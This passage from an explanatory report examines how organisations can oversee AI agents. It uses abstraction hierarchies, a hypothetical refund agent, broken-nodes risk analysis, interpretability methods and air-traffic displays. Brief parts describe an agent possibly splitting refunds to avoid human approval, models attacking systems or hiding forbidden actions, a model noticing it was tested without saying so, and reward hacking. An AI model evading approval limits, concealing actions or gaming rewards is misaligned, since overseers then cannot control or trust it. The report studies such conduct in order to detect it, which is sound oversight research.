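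The base hierarchy is the same in both cases, so a firm could replace one algorithm with the other, or with a neural network, and would only have to change the layer. Obolonkova's hierarchy of the text classifier would also stay the same after a similar replacement, which was a weakness there because the aim was to describe the AI system. Here it is an advantage because companies often replace the language model behind an agent, and an overseer whose display depends on how a particular model works might have to start again each time.

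The trading hierarchy also contains something close to the mass balance of a water tank. Buying adds to a trader's holding and selling reduces it:

new holding = old holding + shares bought − shares sold

If a trading algorithm starts with 10,000 shares, buys 6,000 and sells 2,000, it must end with 14,000. If its account shows 13,000, the records contain an error or are missing a transaction. An overseer can conclude this without knowing anything about the algorithm's strategy.

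The hierarchy does not describe how the algorithm reaches a decision. The researchers used decision ladders for that, and could mark the algorithm's steps on them because they knew its rules. If a neural network chose the trades, an analyst could still mark the market data that went in and the orders that came out, but could fill in few of the steps in between.

Even for ordinary algorithms, the researchers had trouble finding out who does what. Trading firms rarely publish details of their systems, and confidentiality severely limited direct observation of professional traders. The researchers relied on published descriptions, one researcher's experience at a trading software company, and discussions with traders who worked there. The descriptions did not cover who was responsible for legal compliance in the trend-following system, for example, so they followed the experts' suggestion that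 the trader should be responsible.

This secrecy put the researchers in a position similar to that of someone overseeing opaque AI. They could describe markets, orders and accounts in some detail, but they could not see real firms' algorithms. The layer on top is less certain, since it may not match how any particular firm divides the work. The model is also only a demonstration on paper, so we don't yet know whether a display based on it would help traders supervise an algorithm better.

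### A refund agent

The same approach would work for a language-model agent that pays refunds. In a hypothetical example, an online shop sells a single product for $49. Its agent reads customers' messages, looks up their orders and sends refunds through a payment service. Any refund above $50 needs a person's approval, and the agent may pay out at most $10,000 a day. The shop's policy is to refund customers only after the warehouse has received their returned goods.

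| Level | In the refund domain |
|---|---|
| Functional purpose | Pay customers what the shop owes them, and no more |
| Abstract function | Balance between refunds paid and goods returned; daily budget of $10,000 |
| Generalised function | Receiving returns, establishing who is owed money, approving large refunds, paying, keeping records |
| Physical function | Warehouse scanner, order database, payment service, approval queue with its $50 limit |
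| Physical form | Individual parcels, orders and payments, with their dates and amounts |

The table omits the language model. It includes the payment service because that is existing automation whose function people know. The scanner is a means of receiving returns, and the shop needs to know what has come back in order to keep its payments in balance with the goods.

One day, the agent pays 180 refunds of $49 each, while the warehouse receives 120 returned products. An overseer could make three checks:

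| Check | Allowed | Actual | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each refund | $50 without approval | $49 | Within the limit |
| Total for the day | $10,000 | $8,820 | Within the budget |
| Total compared with returns | 120 × $49 = $5,880 | $8,820 | $2,940 too much |

Neither the individual payments nor their total breaks a limit. The overseer can find the fault only by comparing two quantities recorded by different parts of the shop, as with the meters on the tank. An overseer who read the agent's 180 conversations one at a time might find them all polite and plausible.

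The overseer can then follow the links downwards and match payments to parcels by order number. If the payments belong to 120 orders, all with a returned parcel, but 60 of these orders have two payments, the fault is in the payment process, and the agent may have repeated payments after a connection failed. If there are instead 180 orders with one payment each, and 60 of them have no parcel, the agent has paid people who were not yet entitled to a refund. The gap is $2,940 in both cases, but the overseer would look for the cause in different places.

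The totals show only the smallest possible error. If the agent had also refused to pay 20 customers who had returned their goods, 80 of its 180 payments would be unjustified, but the totals would be the same. The display should therefore match individual orders as well as compare sums.

Comparing refunds with returns works only if the shop requires a return for each refund, and a manager may have waived that rule for the day because of a faulty batch. The gap is therefore a reason to investigate, not proof of a fault, and it is only as reliable as the shop's records. A gap at the end of the day would also be normal if the shop refunded customers as soon as they posted their parcels, and the overseer would then have to follow each order until its parcel was due.

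Engineers can make the policy harder to break by changing the payment service so that it rejects any refund without a matching warehouse scan and any second refund for the same order. This would turn a rule about what is acceptable into a limit on what the agent can do through that service. It would have stopped all 60 unjustified payments, whichever of the two faults caused them, and the engineers would not need to know why the model had tried to make them.

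### What remains unexplained about the agent

The approach is not meant to reveal that reason. In this shop, refunds of $49 fall just under the $50 limit because $49 is the price, though they might look like an attempt to avoid human approval. If the product cost $98 and the agent had split each refund into two payments of $49, the overseer could see the split on the display. The display would not reveal whether the model had split the payments to get round the limit, to match a pattern in old records or because it misunderstood an instruction.

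Clearer wording might solve the problem if the model misunderstood an instruction, but if it was avoiding approval, it might look for another way to avoid it once engineers had blocked this one. The overseer can stop the payments in either case, but cannot tell from the accounts which repair will last.

A model of the environment also does not explain the agent's abilities. If the agent handles 1,000 refunds correctly, the overseer has evidence about refunds of that kind, but cannot use the refund hierarchy to work out how the agent will respond to a message in another language or a new type of fraud. The hierarchy helps mainly with the detection that Article 14 calls for. The overseer would still need tests of the agent to learn its capacities and limitations.

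## The case for analysing the whole organisation around the AI

A display of refunds and returns helps only if somebody looks at it, understands it and has the authority to act. It can also look normal while customers go without their money. Suppose the shop has changed its payment service to reject any refund without a warehouse scan, and the scanner then breaks for a day. The warehouse receives 120 returned products but records none of them, so every refund fails. The display shows zero returns and zero refunds, which match, but the shop owes its customers 120 × $49 = $5,880.

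The warehouse staff know that the scanner is broken but are not involved in refunds. The customers know that their money hasn't arrived, but their complaints go to the agent. The overseer could lift the block but hears from neither group. The language model is working properly, and a hierarchy of orders, parcels and payments does not show who should tell whom. This is the main reason for analysing the people, rules, tools and AI together. The best time to do so is before deployment, when the shop can still easily change who does what.

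### More than one person and one machine

Naikar and colleagues (2023), in *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings*, object that most research on automation studies one person working with one machine on one narrow task. Much of this research uses a scale of ten levels, from fully manual to fully automatic. At some levels the machine proposes solutions for a person to approve or veto, and at higher levels it acts largely by itself. Naikar and colleagues doubt that either arrangement suits modern AI in complex settings. Go and chess grandmasters have sometimes been unable to tell in time whether a computer's move was ingenious or a mistake, so a person may have no basis for a veto. But AI systems fail and make things up, so it is not safe to let them act unsupervised.

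Their hypothetical example is an ambulance service in which a machine works out the fastest route to an emergency. A dispatcher overhears a colleague mention a blocked road and suggests a detour to the driver. When the driver reaches the blockage, there turns out to be a way round it across a golf course, and the machine calculates a new route from there. Three people and a machine have shaped the route, so an analyst who studied only the dispatcher and the screen would miss the colleague and the driver.

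Organisation charts can be misleading. Naikar and colleagues cite a field study in which most of the emergency workers interviewed reported breaking standard procedures to serve the organisation's wider goals. Crews on US Navy aircraft carriers shift from a rigid hierarchy to informal arrangements without anyone planning it. So the person who first notices a fault in an AI system may not be the one assigned to watch it.

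AI can also change how people work with each other. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), a speaker named Behrend described a study in which team members collaborated less well after they started using Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. A model of the assistant or of the team's task would probably not have shown this effect.

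Work domain analysis cannot cover all of this alone, because it deliberately leaves out who does the work. It is the first of five stages of cognitive work analysis. The later stages cover what activity the work requires, what strategies are possible, who could carry them out, and what abilities those people or machines would need. Assigning oversight requires at least the stage about who could do the work.

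### The broken-nodes procedure

A research group led by Paul Salmon at the University of the Sunshine Coast in Australia uses work domain analysis to look for risks in advance. The group calls its procedure Work Domain Analysis Broken Nodes. A node is any item in the abstraction hierarchy, such as a purpose, a function or a piece of equipment. The procedure has four steps:

1. Analysts build an abstraction hierarchy of the whole system, including the AI.
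2. They take each node in turn and suppose that it fails, or that the system pursues it wrongly, for instance at the expense of other values.
3. They follow the means-ends links from that node to find out which other functions, values and purposes would suffer.
4. They propose controls, which are safeguards that would prevent the failure or limit the harm.

Applied to the refund shop, with prompt payment added as a value, the procedure might produce entries like these:

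| Node | Supposed failure | Effect | Possible control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse scanner | It stops for a day | Customers wait for $5,880 while the display looks normal | Warehouse staff alert the overseer, who can lift the block |
| Approving large refunds | The only approver is on holiday | Customers who returned two or more products wait | The shop names a deputy |
| Keeping records | The agent's log omits failed payments | The overseer cannot see why the agent paid twice | The display takes its data from the payment service |
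| Prompt payment | The agent puts speed above accuracy | It pays customers before their goods arrive | The payment service requires a scan |

In the last row, the agent is doing something the shop wants, but too single-mindedly. Nothing has broken down, so an analyst who looked only for faulty parts would miss this kind of risk. The second step therefore also covers functions and values that the system pursues wrongly.

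The analysts don't have to foresee every cause of a failure. The entry for the scanner applies whether it fails because of a power cut, a software update or a strike, so the procedure keeps some of the original method's advantage with unforeseen faults. However, breaking one node at a time can miss combinations of failures. The scanner failure lasts all day partly because the customers' complaints go to the agent. A hierarchy with 20 nodes has 190 pairs, and few analysts would have time to trace them all.

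Researchers had already used the abstraction hierarchy in a similar way on railways. *Pathways to Failure* describes an exploratory study of level crossings in which they used it to predict a range of ways a train and a road user could collide. Because the hierarchy does not specify who is acting, the analysis focused on the relationships between parts of the crossing rather than on careless drivers.

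### An imagined combat aircraft

Salmon's group has applied the procedure to a hypothetical uncrewed combat aircraft run by artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities about as broad as a person's. In an early version of the work, *It’s risk, Jim, but not as we know it*, Salmon, McLean and colleagues (2022) used only broken nodes. They concluded that the most critical risks came from the AGI pursuing its goals at the expense of other values, or becoming too intelligent for people to manage, rather than from poor performance.

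Salmon, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *When tomorrow comes*, then combined broken nodes with a related method called broken links, which looks at what happens when connections within the system fail, such as the passing of information from one part to another. They sorted the risks into five classes:

- **Sub-optimal performance:** the system does its job badly.
- **Goal alignment:** the AGI's pursuit of its goals conflicts with what people want.
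- **Super-intelligence:** the AGI becomes too capable for people to manage.
- **Over-control:** control of the system goes too far.
- **Enfeeblement:** people become less capable as they come to depend on the AGI.

According to Salmon and colleagues, existing defence design processes can handle most of the performance risks, but conventional safety management has never had to deal with the goal alignment and super-intelligence risks. The researchers call for new controls on AGI developers, inside the AGI, and in the wider system around it.

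UniSC's project page, *Managing the risks posed by artificial general intelligence*, lists controls inside the AGI, such as common sense, morals and decision rules, and controls in the wider system, such as regulation, operating procedures and monitoring. The wider controls are easier to put in place when the AI system is opaque, because an organisation can write a procedure or appoint a monitor without understanding the neural network. Engineers cannot add common sense to the network as a separate part.

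Work domain analysis suits an unbuilt aircraft better than methods that record how people work. As Naikar and colleagues point out, nobody can observe work with a technology that is not yet in use. But analysts can describe in advance what a combat aircraft is for, what laws its operators must obey and what resources it needs.

The AI is harder to describe in advance, so the analysts had to make assumptions about it. A hierarchy cannot show that a machine will become superintelligent, so analysts can only suppose that it does and work out the consequences. *Summoning the demon* (2023), which uses three methods to analyse an AGI combat aircraft, is therefore better evidence of what an air force should prepare for than of how likely it is to happen. There were no accident reports or operating records to check the findings against, and agreement between the methods adds little if they all rest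 on the same assumptions about the AI.

Analysts are in a stronger position when they can question the people building a system. In *Applying the “SOTEC” framework of sociotechnical risk analysis*, an analyst observed three of the researchers working on a planned robot swarm for a public cloakroom, then went through possible sources of risk with them. The researchers could correct mistaken assumptions about the robots, whereas nobody could do that for the imagined aircraft.

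### Automated cars

Zhang and Lintern started from their model of manual driving and built hierarchies for a partly automated car that needs constant supervision and a highly automated car that needs none under specified conditions. For the level of values, they used the three benefits that people most often expect from automated driving: safety, efficiency and the freedom to do other things on the way. They then compared the hierarchies with real accidents by mapping six crashes onto them, using reports by the US National Transportation Safety Board.

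Four of the crashes involved Tesla cars with Autopilot switched on. In each case the sensors failed to recognise a danger ahead, and the driver wasn't paying attention. Zhang and Lintern traced the problem beyond the sensors and the driver. Their hierarchy includes instruction manuals and sales briefings, since drivers cannot discover the limits of the automation by looking at the car. It also includes the alarm that sounds when a driver lets go of the steering wheel. Some drivers apparently defeat this alarm by moving the wheel occasionally while doing something else.

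The car's software also required both the camera and the radar to detect an obstacle. Suppose each sensor independently detects 90% of obstacles. If both must detect an obstacle, the car will catch 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of them. If one is enough, it will catch 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 99%, but with more false alarms. Engineers make this choice long before the journey, and drivers can't allow for it if they don't know about it.

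The hierarchies also showed how the human and automatic functions depend on each other. Snow can hide lane markings from the sensors and the driver at the same time. The automation may then stop working just when the road has become icy, and a driver who has not been steering will not have felt how the car's handling has changed.

Zhang and Lintern concluded that automation does not clearly support the values people use to justify it, and they put question marks on the links to safety. They warned against generalising from six crashes. They also inferred many of the links themselves, because technical documents seldom explain how one function supports another. They mapped the crashes afterwards, so the exercise shows that the model can describe these accidents, not that it would have predicted them. They still identified things a manufacturer could change, including the briefings, the alarms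 and the rule for combining the sensors.

### A list of risks or a means of supervision

An analysis of this kind can produce a very long list of risks. *Forecasting emergent risks in advanced AI systems* (McLean, King and colleagues, 2023), a sister study, applied the broken-links method to an imagined AGI that manages road transport and identified 363 risks, far too many for one person to watch for at once. Unlike the mass balance of the water tank, such a list also does not show an overseer whether anything is wrong now.

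In reply, supporters can argue that the analysis identifies who needs which information and authority. In the refund shop, the warehouse staff need a way to reach the overseer, the overseer needs to know whether the scanner works, and the shop must let the overseer lift the block. Without these arrangements, a better display of payments would not have helped. A model of the AI or its task environment does not show who has the competence and authority that the EU's AI Act requires of overseers.

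*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) offers some support for this reply, although it uses a different method, System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). An analyst using STPA draws a diagram of who or what controls each process, which commands they give and what feedback they receive. The analyst then looks for unsafe commands and their causes, such as missing feedback. In the refund shop, the diagram would show an overseer who can lift the block but receives no feedback about the scanner. STPA represents authority directly, while the abstraction hierarchy leaves it to a later stage of cognitive work analysis.

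Rismani and colleagues tried STPA on three AI systems: a simple statistical model that warns clinicians of sepsis in premature babies, a learning algorithm that sets insulin doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. They found that the basic steps still applied but needed changes to deal with opacity and complex outputs. They report benefits including a traceable chain from each harm to the people who can reduce it, and continued monitoring for new hazards. These conclusions come mainly from their own experience as analysts, so they do not show that overseers later caught more faults.

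The reply is convincing about preparation but does not fully answer the objection. The analysis can ensure that the right person has the right information and the power to stop the agent. That person still needs some way to recognise a fault that is not on the list, and the constraints of the task environment are more promising for that purpose. The two approaches work best together, with the environment providing the check and the organisational analysis ensuring that somebody can act on it.

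### Applications to language models

No one appears to have published a broken-nodes analysis of a language model in use. The image generators that Rismani and colleagues studied are among the closest examples, since some are built on transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. *Developing a Risk Identification Framework* (2025) covers foundation models, which are large models that people can adapt to many purposes. It sets out a way to identify the risks of a particular use and demonstrates it on a small subset of risks, but it does not use work domain analysis.

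Naikar and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet demonstrated cognitive work analysis for the flexible teams of people and AI they envisage. They also worry about the effort, because an analyst has to work through several stages for a whole organisation instead of one person and one machine. Language models might eventually do some of this work. In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025) had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out risk assessments by themselves, using STPA and another system safety method, and found weaknesses in both models' analyses. Newer models may do better. The work also recurs whenever an organisation gives an agent a new tool, because the analysts then have new nodes and links to check.

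## Whether a neural network's internal functions can be identified

An abstraction hierarchy needs known functions and means-ends links, which a trained neural network does not come with. A sceptic can argue that drawing a hierarchy anyway is worse than having none, because it can mislead the overseer. Suppose an analyst draws a diagram of the language model in the refund agent, with one part labelled "checks whether the parcel has arrived" and a link from it to "decides whether to pay". The diagram looks right because a careful clerk would work that way. If the model instead pays whenever a customer sounds certain, an overseer who trusts the diagram will search the parcel records for the cause of a bad refund, while an overseer without one would at least know that the cause was unknown.

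Analysts can check a diagram of a plant against the engineers' drawings, but a neural network has no such drawings. Researchers can instead test a proposed means-ends link inside the network by experiment, because the link implies that changing one part will change the result in a particular way. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, point out that a network is a closed system in which researchers can observe and alter every number. They can stop the network halfway through a calculation, copy part of its internal state into a different run, and let that run continue.

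### Swapping values between two runs

Geiger and colleagues explain the method with an imaginary network that adds three numbers from 0 to 9. A person might add the first two numbers and then add the third. The hypothesis is that the network does the same, so that one location inside it holds the sum of the first two numbers and another holds the third.

To test this, researchers run the network on (4, 5, 6) and copy the activations (the numbers that the network has calculated) at the first location. They then run it on (1, 2, 3), but overwrite the activations at that location with the copied ones. Normally the second run would give 6. If the hypothesis is right, the network now has 4 + 5 = 9 in place of 1 + 2 = 3, and the output should be 9 + 3 = 12. Other hypotheses predict other outputs:

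| What the location holds | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| The sum of the first two numbers | 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 |
| The first number only | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| The second number only | 1 + 5 + 3 = 9 |
| The sum of all three numbers | 4 + 5 + 6 = 15 |
| Nothing that affects the output | 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 |

One swap cannot distinguish the second row from the third, but copying from (4, 8, 6) instead would give 9 if the location holds the first number and 12 if it holds the second. There are 1,000 possible inputs, so there are a million ordered pairs to try. If every swap at both locations gives the predicted output, the simple method of addition is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning that changing a variable in the method has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network.

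Real networks seldom match a hypothesis perfectly. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) measures partial success as the share of swaps that come out as predicted:

interchange intervention accuracy = swaps with the predicted output / all swaps

If 920 of 1,000 swaps give the predicted output, the accuracy is 92%. This figure has to be compared with a baseline, because on a task with only two equally common answers, swaps at a location unrelated to the function can still give the predicted output about 50% of the time.

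A means-ends link requires that a part does something, which is a stricter test than whether the part contains information. Researchers often train a small model, called a probe, to read some quantity from a network's activations. Geiger and colleagues constructed a simple network in which a probe finds information that has no effect on the output. Similarly, a gauge on a disconnected pipe can give a correct reading even though the pipe contributes nothing to the plant.

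Obolonkova's hierarchy for a text classifier left the inside of BERT empty, but the method has worked on a similar network. Geiger and colleagues trained a BERT-based model to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using sentences with many words such as "every", "no" and "not every". The model was right 88% of the time, and swaps showed that it had partly adopted the structure of the logical procedure that generated the correct answers. An older type of network scored 46% and showed no such structure. However, the researchers knew which procedure to look for because the dataset came from it, and nobody has a comparable procedure for answering customers' complaints.

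Later work has applied the method to language models. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) trained GPT-2 small, an early language model, to add three numbers and compared five hypotheses about each layer: that it had added none of the numbers yet, one of the three possible pairs, or all three. Even on this task, an explanation could be only partly faithful to the network. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) used swaps to study how Llama, a family of language models from Meta, reasons about things that repeat in a cycle, and concluded that Llama uses ordinary base-10 addition.

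Engineers can also assign functions to parts of a network during training, so that the functions are known from the start, as they are in an industrial plant. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* describes a training method that swaps values inside the network and adjusts the weights until the outputs match those of a chosen algorithm. But this method requires an existing algorithm, and companies use language models largely for tasks that no one can write an algorithm for.

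### Features and circuits

For most of what a language model does, researchers have to find the parts before they can test them. Many individual neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, so researchers began to look for features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to something recognisable, such as a place name or a polite refusal. A circuit is a set of features and their influence on one another.

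A common way to find circuits is to train a second network, called a transcoder, that imitates some of the model's internal calculations with features that people can label more easily. Researchers then draw an attribution graph for a particular prompt. Its nodes are the pieces of the input text, the active features and the output, and its edges show how strongly each node directly affects another. The transcoder's imitation is never exact, so researchers add "error nodes" for whatever the features fail to reproduce.

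Researchers can use error nodes to measure how much of the behaviour the labelled parts cover. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compared four types of transcoder on 100 prompts. In the best type, 62% of the influence from input to output passed only through non-error nodes. The other 38% passed through at least one error node, so part of its route was unexplained.

The same transcoder scored 90% on completeness, a more lenient measure of how much of each node's direct input comes from identified nodes. The two figures are compatible because small gaps compound along a path. If 90% of the influence at each step came from identified nodes, only 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% would avoid the error nodes over five steps. An overseer who follows means-ends links from a bad refund back to its source has the same problem, since each additional link could lead to a box marked "unknown".

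An attribution graph is also much narrower than an abstraction hierarchy of a plant, because it describes one run rather than every run. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains that the model with its substitute parts behaves exactly like the original only on the prompt in question, because the error terms are specific to that prompt. The method also treats the model's attention patterns as fixed. Attention moves information between parts of a text, so the graph for a refund agent might show how an order number led to a payment, but not why the model drew on that order number instead of another in the same message.

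Some researchers think the parts of a network are easier to understand than this suggests. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers were wrong to give up on interpreting single neurons. Preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a language model from Alibaba, suggest that about 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activity, counted separately) have one main function. About 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and better-designed networks.

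The figures depend on what counts as one job, as Cammarata acknowledges. One neuron responds to the *Titanic*, but it also responds more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Knowing what a neuron responds to also supplies only part of a hierarchy, which must show what the response is for. A neuron that responds to the word "refund" might help the model to approve payments, refuse them or merely spell the word.

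The blogger testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, welcomes Goodfire's work but notes that researchers took up interpretability partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in untested situations. A label that fits a neuron's activity on ordinary text may not fit its activity on a new type of fraud, where overseers need the label most.

### Several explanations for one network

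Even a perfect score does not guarantee that an explanation is unique. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studied networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise.

A network can compute XOR in several ways. It could check that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. Or it could check for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first", and output 1 if either is true. The researchers tested two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways of matching them to the network that passed every swap, including perfect matches for both algorithms.

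They also searched in the opposite direction, first finding parts of the network that could do the whole job alone and then asking what each neuron in them computed. They found 85 such circuits with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each, for a total of 45,543 explanations. Most of the explanations from the two searches were incompatible with each other.

Larger networks had more explanations. As hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 when the researchers started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of networks had exactly one match with an algorithm. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but the decline was no longer statistically significant beyond four functions.

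These were toy networks, and language models differ greatly from them in size, design and training. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might disappear in larger models but argue that somebody would have to show why. As a first step, they trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

It is also debatable whether an explanation has to be unique. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which start from different quantities but give the same predictions. On a pragmatic view, an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control the network. Méloux and colleagues mention a similar dispute over swaps that may activate pathways the network does not normally use. Critics objected that the resulting explanation misrepresents the mechanism, and the method's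 defenders replied that the explanation still predicts the intervention's effects.

Overseers can accept the pragmatic view as long as the competing explanations lead to the same repair, but in the XOR example they may not. If the network uses the first method and the part that detects "both" gets stuck at 0, the network will wrongly output 1 when both inputs are 1. The second method has no such part, so someone who believed the network used it would look for a fault that does not exist. Researchers who realise that there are two possible explanations could try to distinguish them with another experiment, such as disabling the suspected part.

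### When the translation does the work

A function is often spread over many neurons that also do other things. To find it, researchers first need an alignment map, which translates the network's activations into the variables of a proposed algorithm and back. Most use linear maps, which only form weighted sums of the activations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when the maps can be arbitrarily complex.

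They proved that it will then match any algorithm to any network, given five assumptions:

- The possible inputs form a list that one could number, as texts do.
- No layer loses any information about the input.
- Each layer has some possible state that leads to any given output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task correctly.

The second and third assumptions explain most of the result. Suppose the adding network keeps its three numbers separate until the last layer and never calculates the sum of the first two. A powerful enough translation could take 4 and 5, add them, and produce activations that make the network output 12. The swap would succeed, but the translation would have done the addition instead of the network.

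Experiments showed that this also happens in practice. In one task, a model reads a sentence in which two people appear and one gives something to the other, and it has to name the recipient. Sutter and colleagues tested the Pythia models, a family of small language models, against a simple algorithm for this task. With a complex translation, the accuracy of the swaps reached 100% even for models whose weights were still random. Such models cannot do the task, so the perfect score is not evidence of how a model does it. These models also break the fifth assumption, so the problem extends beyond the cases covered by the proof.

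Linear translations were more informative. They came close to perfect accuracy only in the fully trained model, and otherwise roughly matched how well the model did the task. But they sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they may also have learned part of the task. Researchers who use only linear translations may also miss information, because there is good evidence that networks store some of it in non-linear ways. Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to decide how complex a translation to allow.

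The proof shows only that a suitable translation exists, not that researchers can learn one that works on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues trained a translation on one set of names and tested it on another, it had low accuracy. This suggests that researchers who want to add a link to a hierarchy should keep the translation simple, test it on inputs unlike those they used to find it, and try the same procedure on an untrained network. If the untrained network scores as well, they should leave the link out.

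### The retreat from complete accounts

The groups with the best access to large models no longer aim mainly for a complete account of how these models work. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had given up ambitious reverse-engineering in favour of more practical problems. Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Anthropic's team had long tried to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now concentrates on research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

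Lindsey reports that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has been difficult to produce. But there are pressing reasons to look inside models even without a complete account. Newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor only the written text may miss more. Anthropic also has to investigate cases where its models have attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

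Researchers have made more progress with tools that turn internal activity into text, and Anthropic already uses them as a basis for monitoring its models. Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a leading example. One language model describes a set of activations in words, and another tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model's activations indicated that it was being tested, although its written output did not mention this. The researchers confirmed such findings with other methods.

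A description can allow accurate reconstruction and still contain false statements. A police artist might draw a good likeness from a witness's description even if the witness had invented the colour of the suspect's shoes. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) therefore argues for checking claims individually. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that standard training makes the descriptions more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also adds more unsupported details. They limited this increase by using a different training signal. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced the number of false claims but found that prolonged training can worsen performance on some auditing tasks.

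A description of this kind falls well short of a hierarchy. It may identify what a model represents at one point in a text, but it does not establish what the model uses that information for. Researchers could use it to form a hypothesis, which they would then have to test with swaps.

### A few tested links for a narrow purpose

Supporters of modelling the AI system can reply that overseers don't need a complete hierarchy. A monitor can be useful without any links. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model earns credit by cheating instead of doing the task. Goodfire built probes that detect this signal in real time. A probe can warn of cheating even if the signal doesn't cause it. But because the probe doesn't identify a cause, it gives little help in fixing the problem.

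Testing a few links between a language model's activations and its decisions might be more useful. In the refund shop, researchers could look for a location in the model that represents whether a customer's returned parcel has arrived. They would copy the activations there from runs where the parcel has arrived into runs where it hasn't, and see whether the agent then pays the refund. If it does, and the result holds for new customers and differently worded messages, they have evidence that the location is linked to the decision to pay.

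The shop could then display the internal reading next to the warehouse scan. Suppose the agent is about to refund a customer whose parcel has not arrived at the warehouse. If the internal reading is "arrived", the model has probably misread the records, and clearer records may solve the problem. If the reading is "not arrived", something else is driving the payment, and clearer records will not help. The shop could not tell which case applies from the accounts alone. The scan and the internal reading would also work somewhat like separate instruments on a tank, but they are not fully independent, because if the scanner records a parcel that never came, the model will see the same false record and the two will agree.

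This makes the reply persuasive for questions chosen in advance, but much weaker for faults that nobody foresaw, which are the main reason for using work domain analysis. An operator can detect an unexpected leak from a tank's mass balance only because the operator has meters on all the known pipes. A network with a few tested links is more like a tank with many unmetered pipes, so an overseer who sees normal readings cannot conclude that nothing else is influencing the payments. To rule out a hidden influence, researchers would need something much closer to the complete account that has proved so difficult to produce.

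## Whether constraint displays help people judge automated advice

In theory, a domain display lets supervisors recognize and refuse unsafe advice by showing them the constraints it would violate, even if they cannot rule out hidden influences inside the AI system that produced it. Researchers have tested this mostly in air traffic control, where a computer recommends a new course or speed and a person decides whether to follow it.

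The experiments measured different kinds of success. Better diagnosis means people find out what has gone wrong and where. Better decisions mean they follow good advice and reject bad advice. Greater acceptance means only that they follow more advice. If 10 of 16 recommendations are sound, someone who accepts all 16 is right 10 times without evaluating any of them.

### The solution space diagram

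Two of the main experiments used the solution space diagram, a controller's version of the cockpit display that draws an aircraft's heading and speed as an arrow. It appears as a ring around whichever aircraft the controller selects on the radar screen. The ring's inner and outer edges mark the lowest and highest speeds the aircraft can fly. Each nearby aircraft adds a triangle covering every combination of heading and speed that would bring the two aircraft within 5 nautical miles of each other. To avoid a conflict, the controller must keep the arrow's tip outside the triangles.

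The earlier example of two aircraft crossing at right angles shows how the geometry works. Each is 40 nautical miles from the crossing point, so they are √(40² + 40²) ≈ 56.6 nautical miles apart. Seen from the first aircraft, a circle of 5 nautical miles around the second covers an angle of:

2 × arcsin(5 / 56.6) ≈ 10 degrees

The triangle has the same angle, and the first aircraft's arrow ends in the middle of it. The controller can see that slowing to about 400 knots or turning just over 10 degrees to either side would take the arrow out of the triangle. The diagram does not recommend one solution over the other.

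A triangle's shape is also a clue to which aircraft it belongs to. It points roughly towards that aircraft and is wider if the aircraft is close. At 20 nautical miles, the angle would be 29 degrees instead of 10. The connection between a constraint and the aircraft that causes it is a means-ends link, which a controller has to infer from these clues.

### A position error that hides a conflict

In 2017, researchers at Delft University of Technology published an experiment on what happens when the data behind the diagram are wrong. Radar measures where aircraft are, but a computer also needs information such as each aircraft's planned route and speed limits to give good advice. Aircraft can broadcast this information along with their position. Field studies had found broadcast positions up to 7.5 nautical miles from the radar position. Delayed or missing updates were among the main causes,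 and they mostly made an aircraft appear at the wrong point along its own track.

In the crossing example, such an error could hide the conflict completely. Suppose the second aircraft's broadcast puts it 47.5 nautical miles from the crossing point, when it is really 40 away. The computer would then expect the two aircraft to miss each other by:

7.5 / √2 ≈ 5.3 nautical miles

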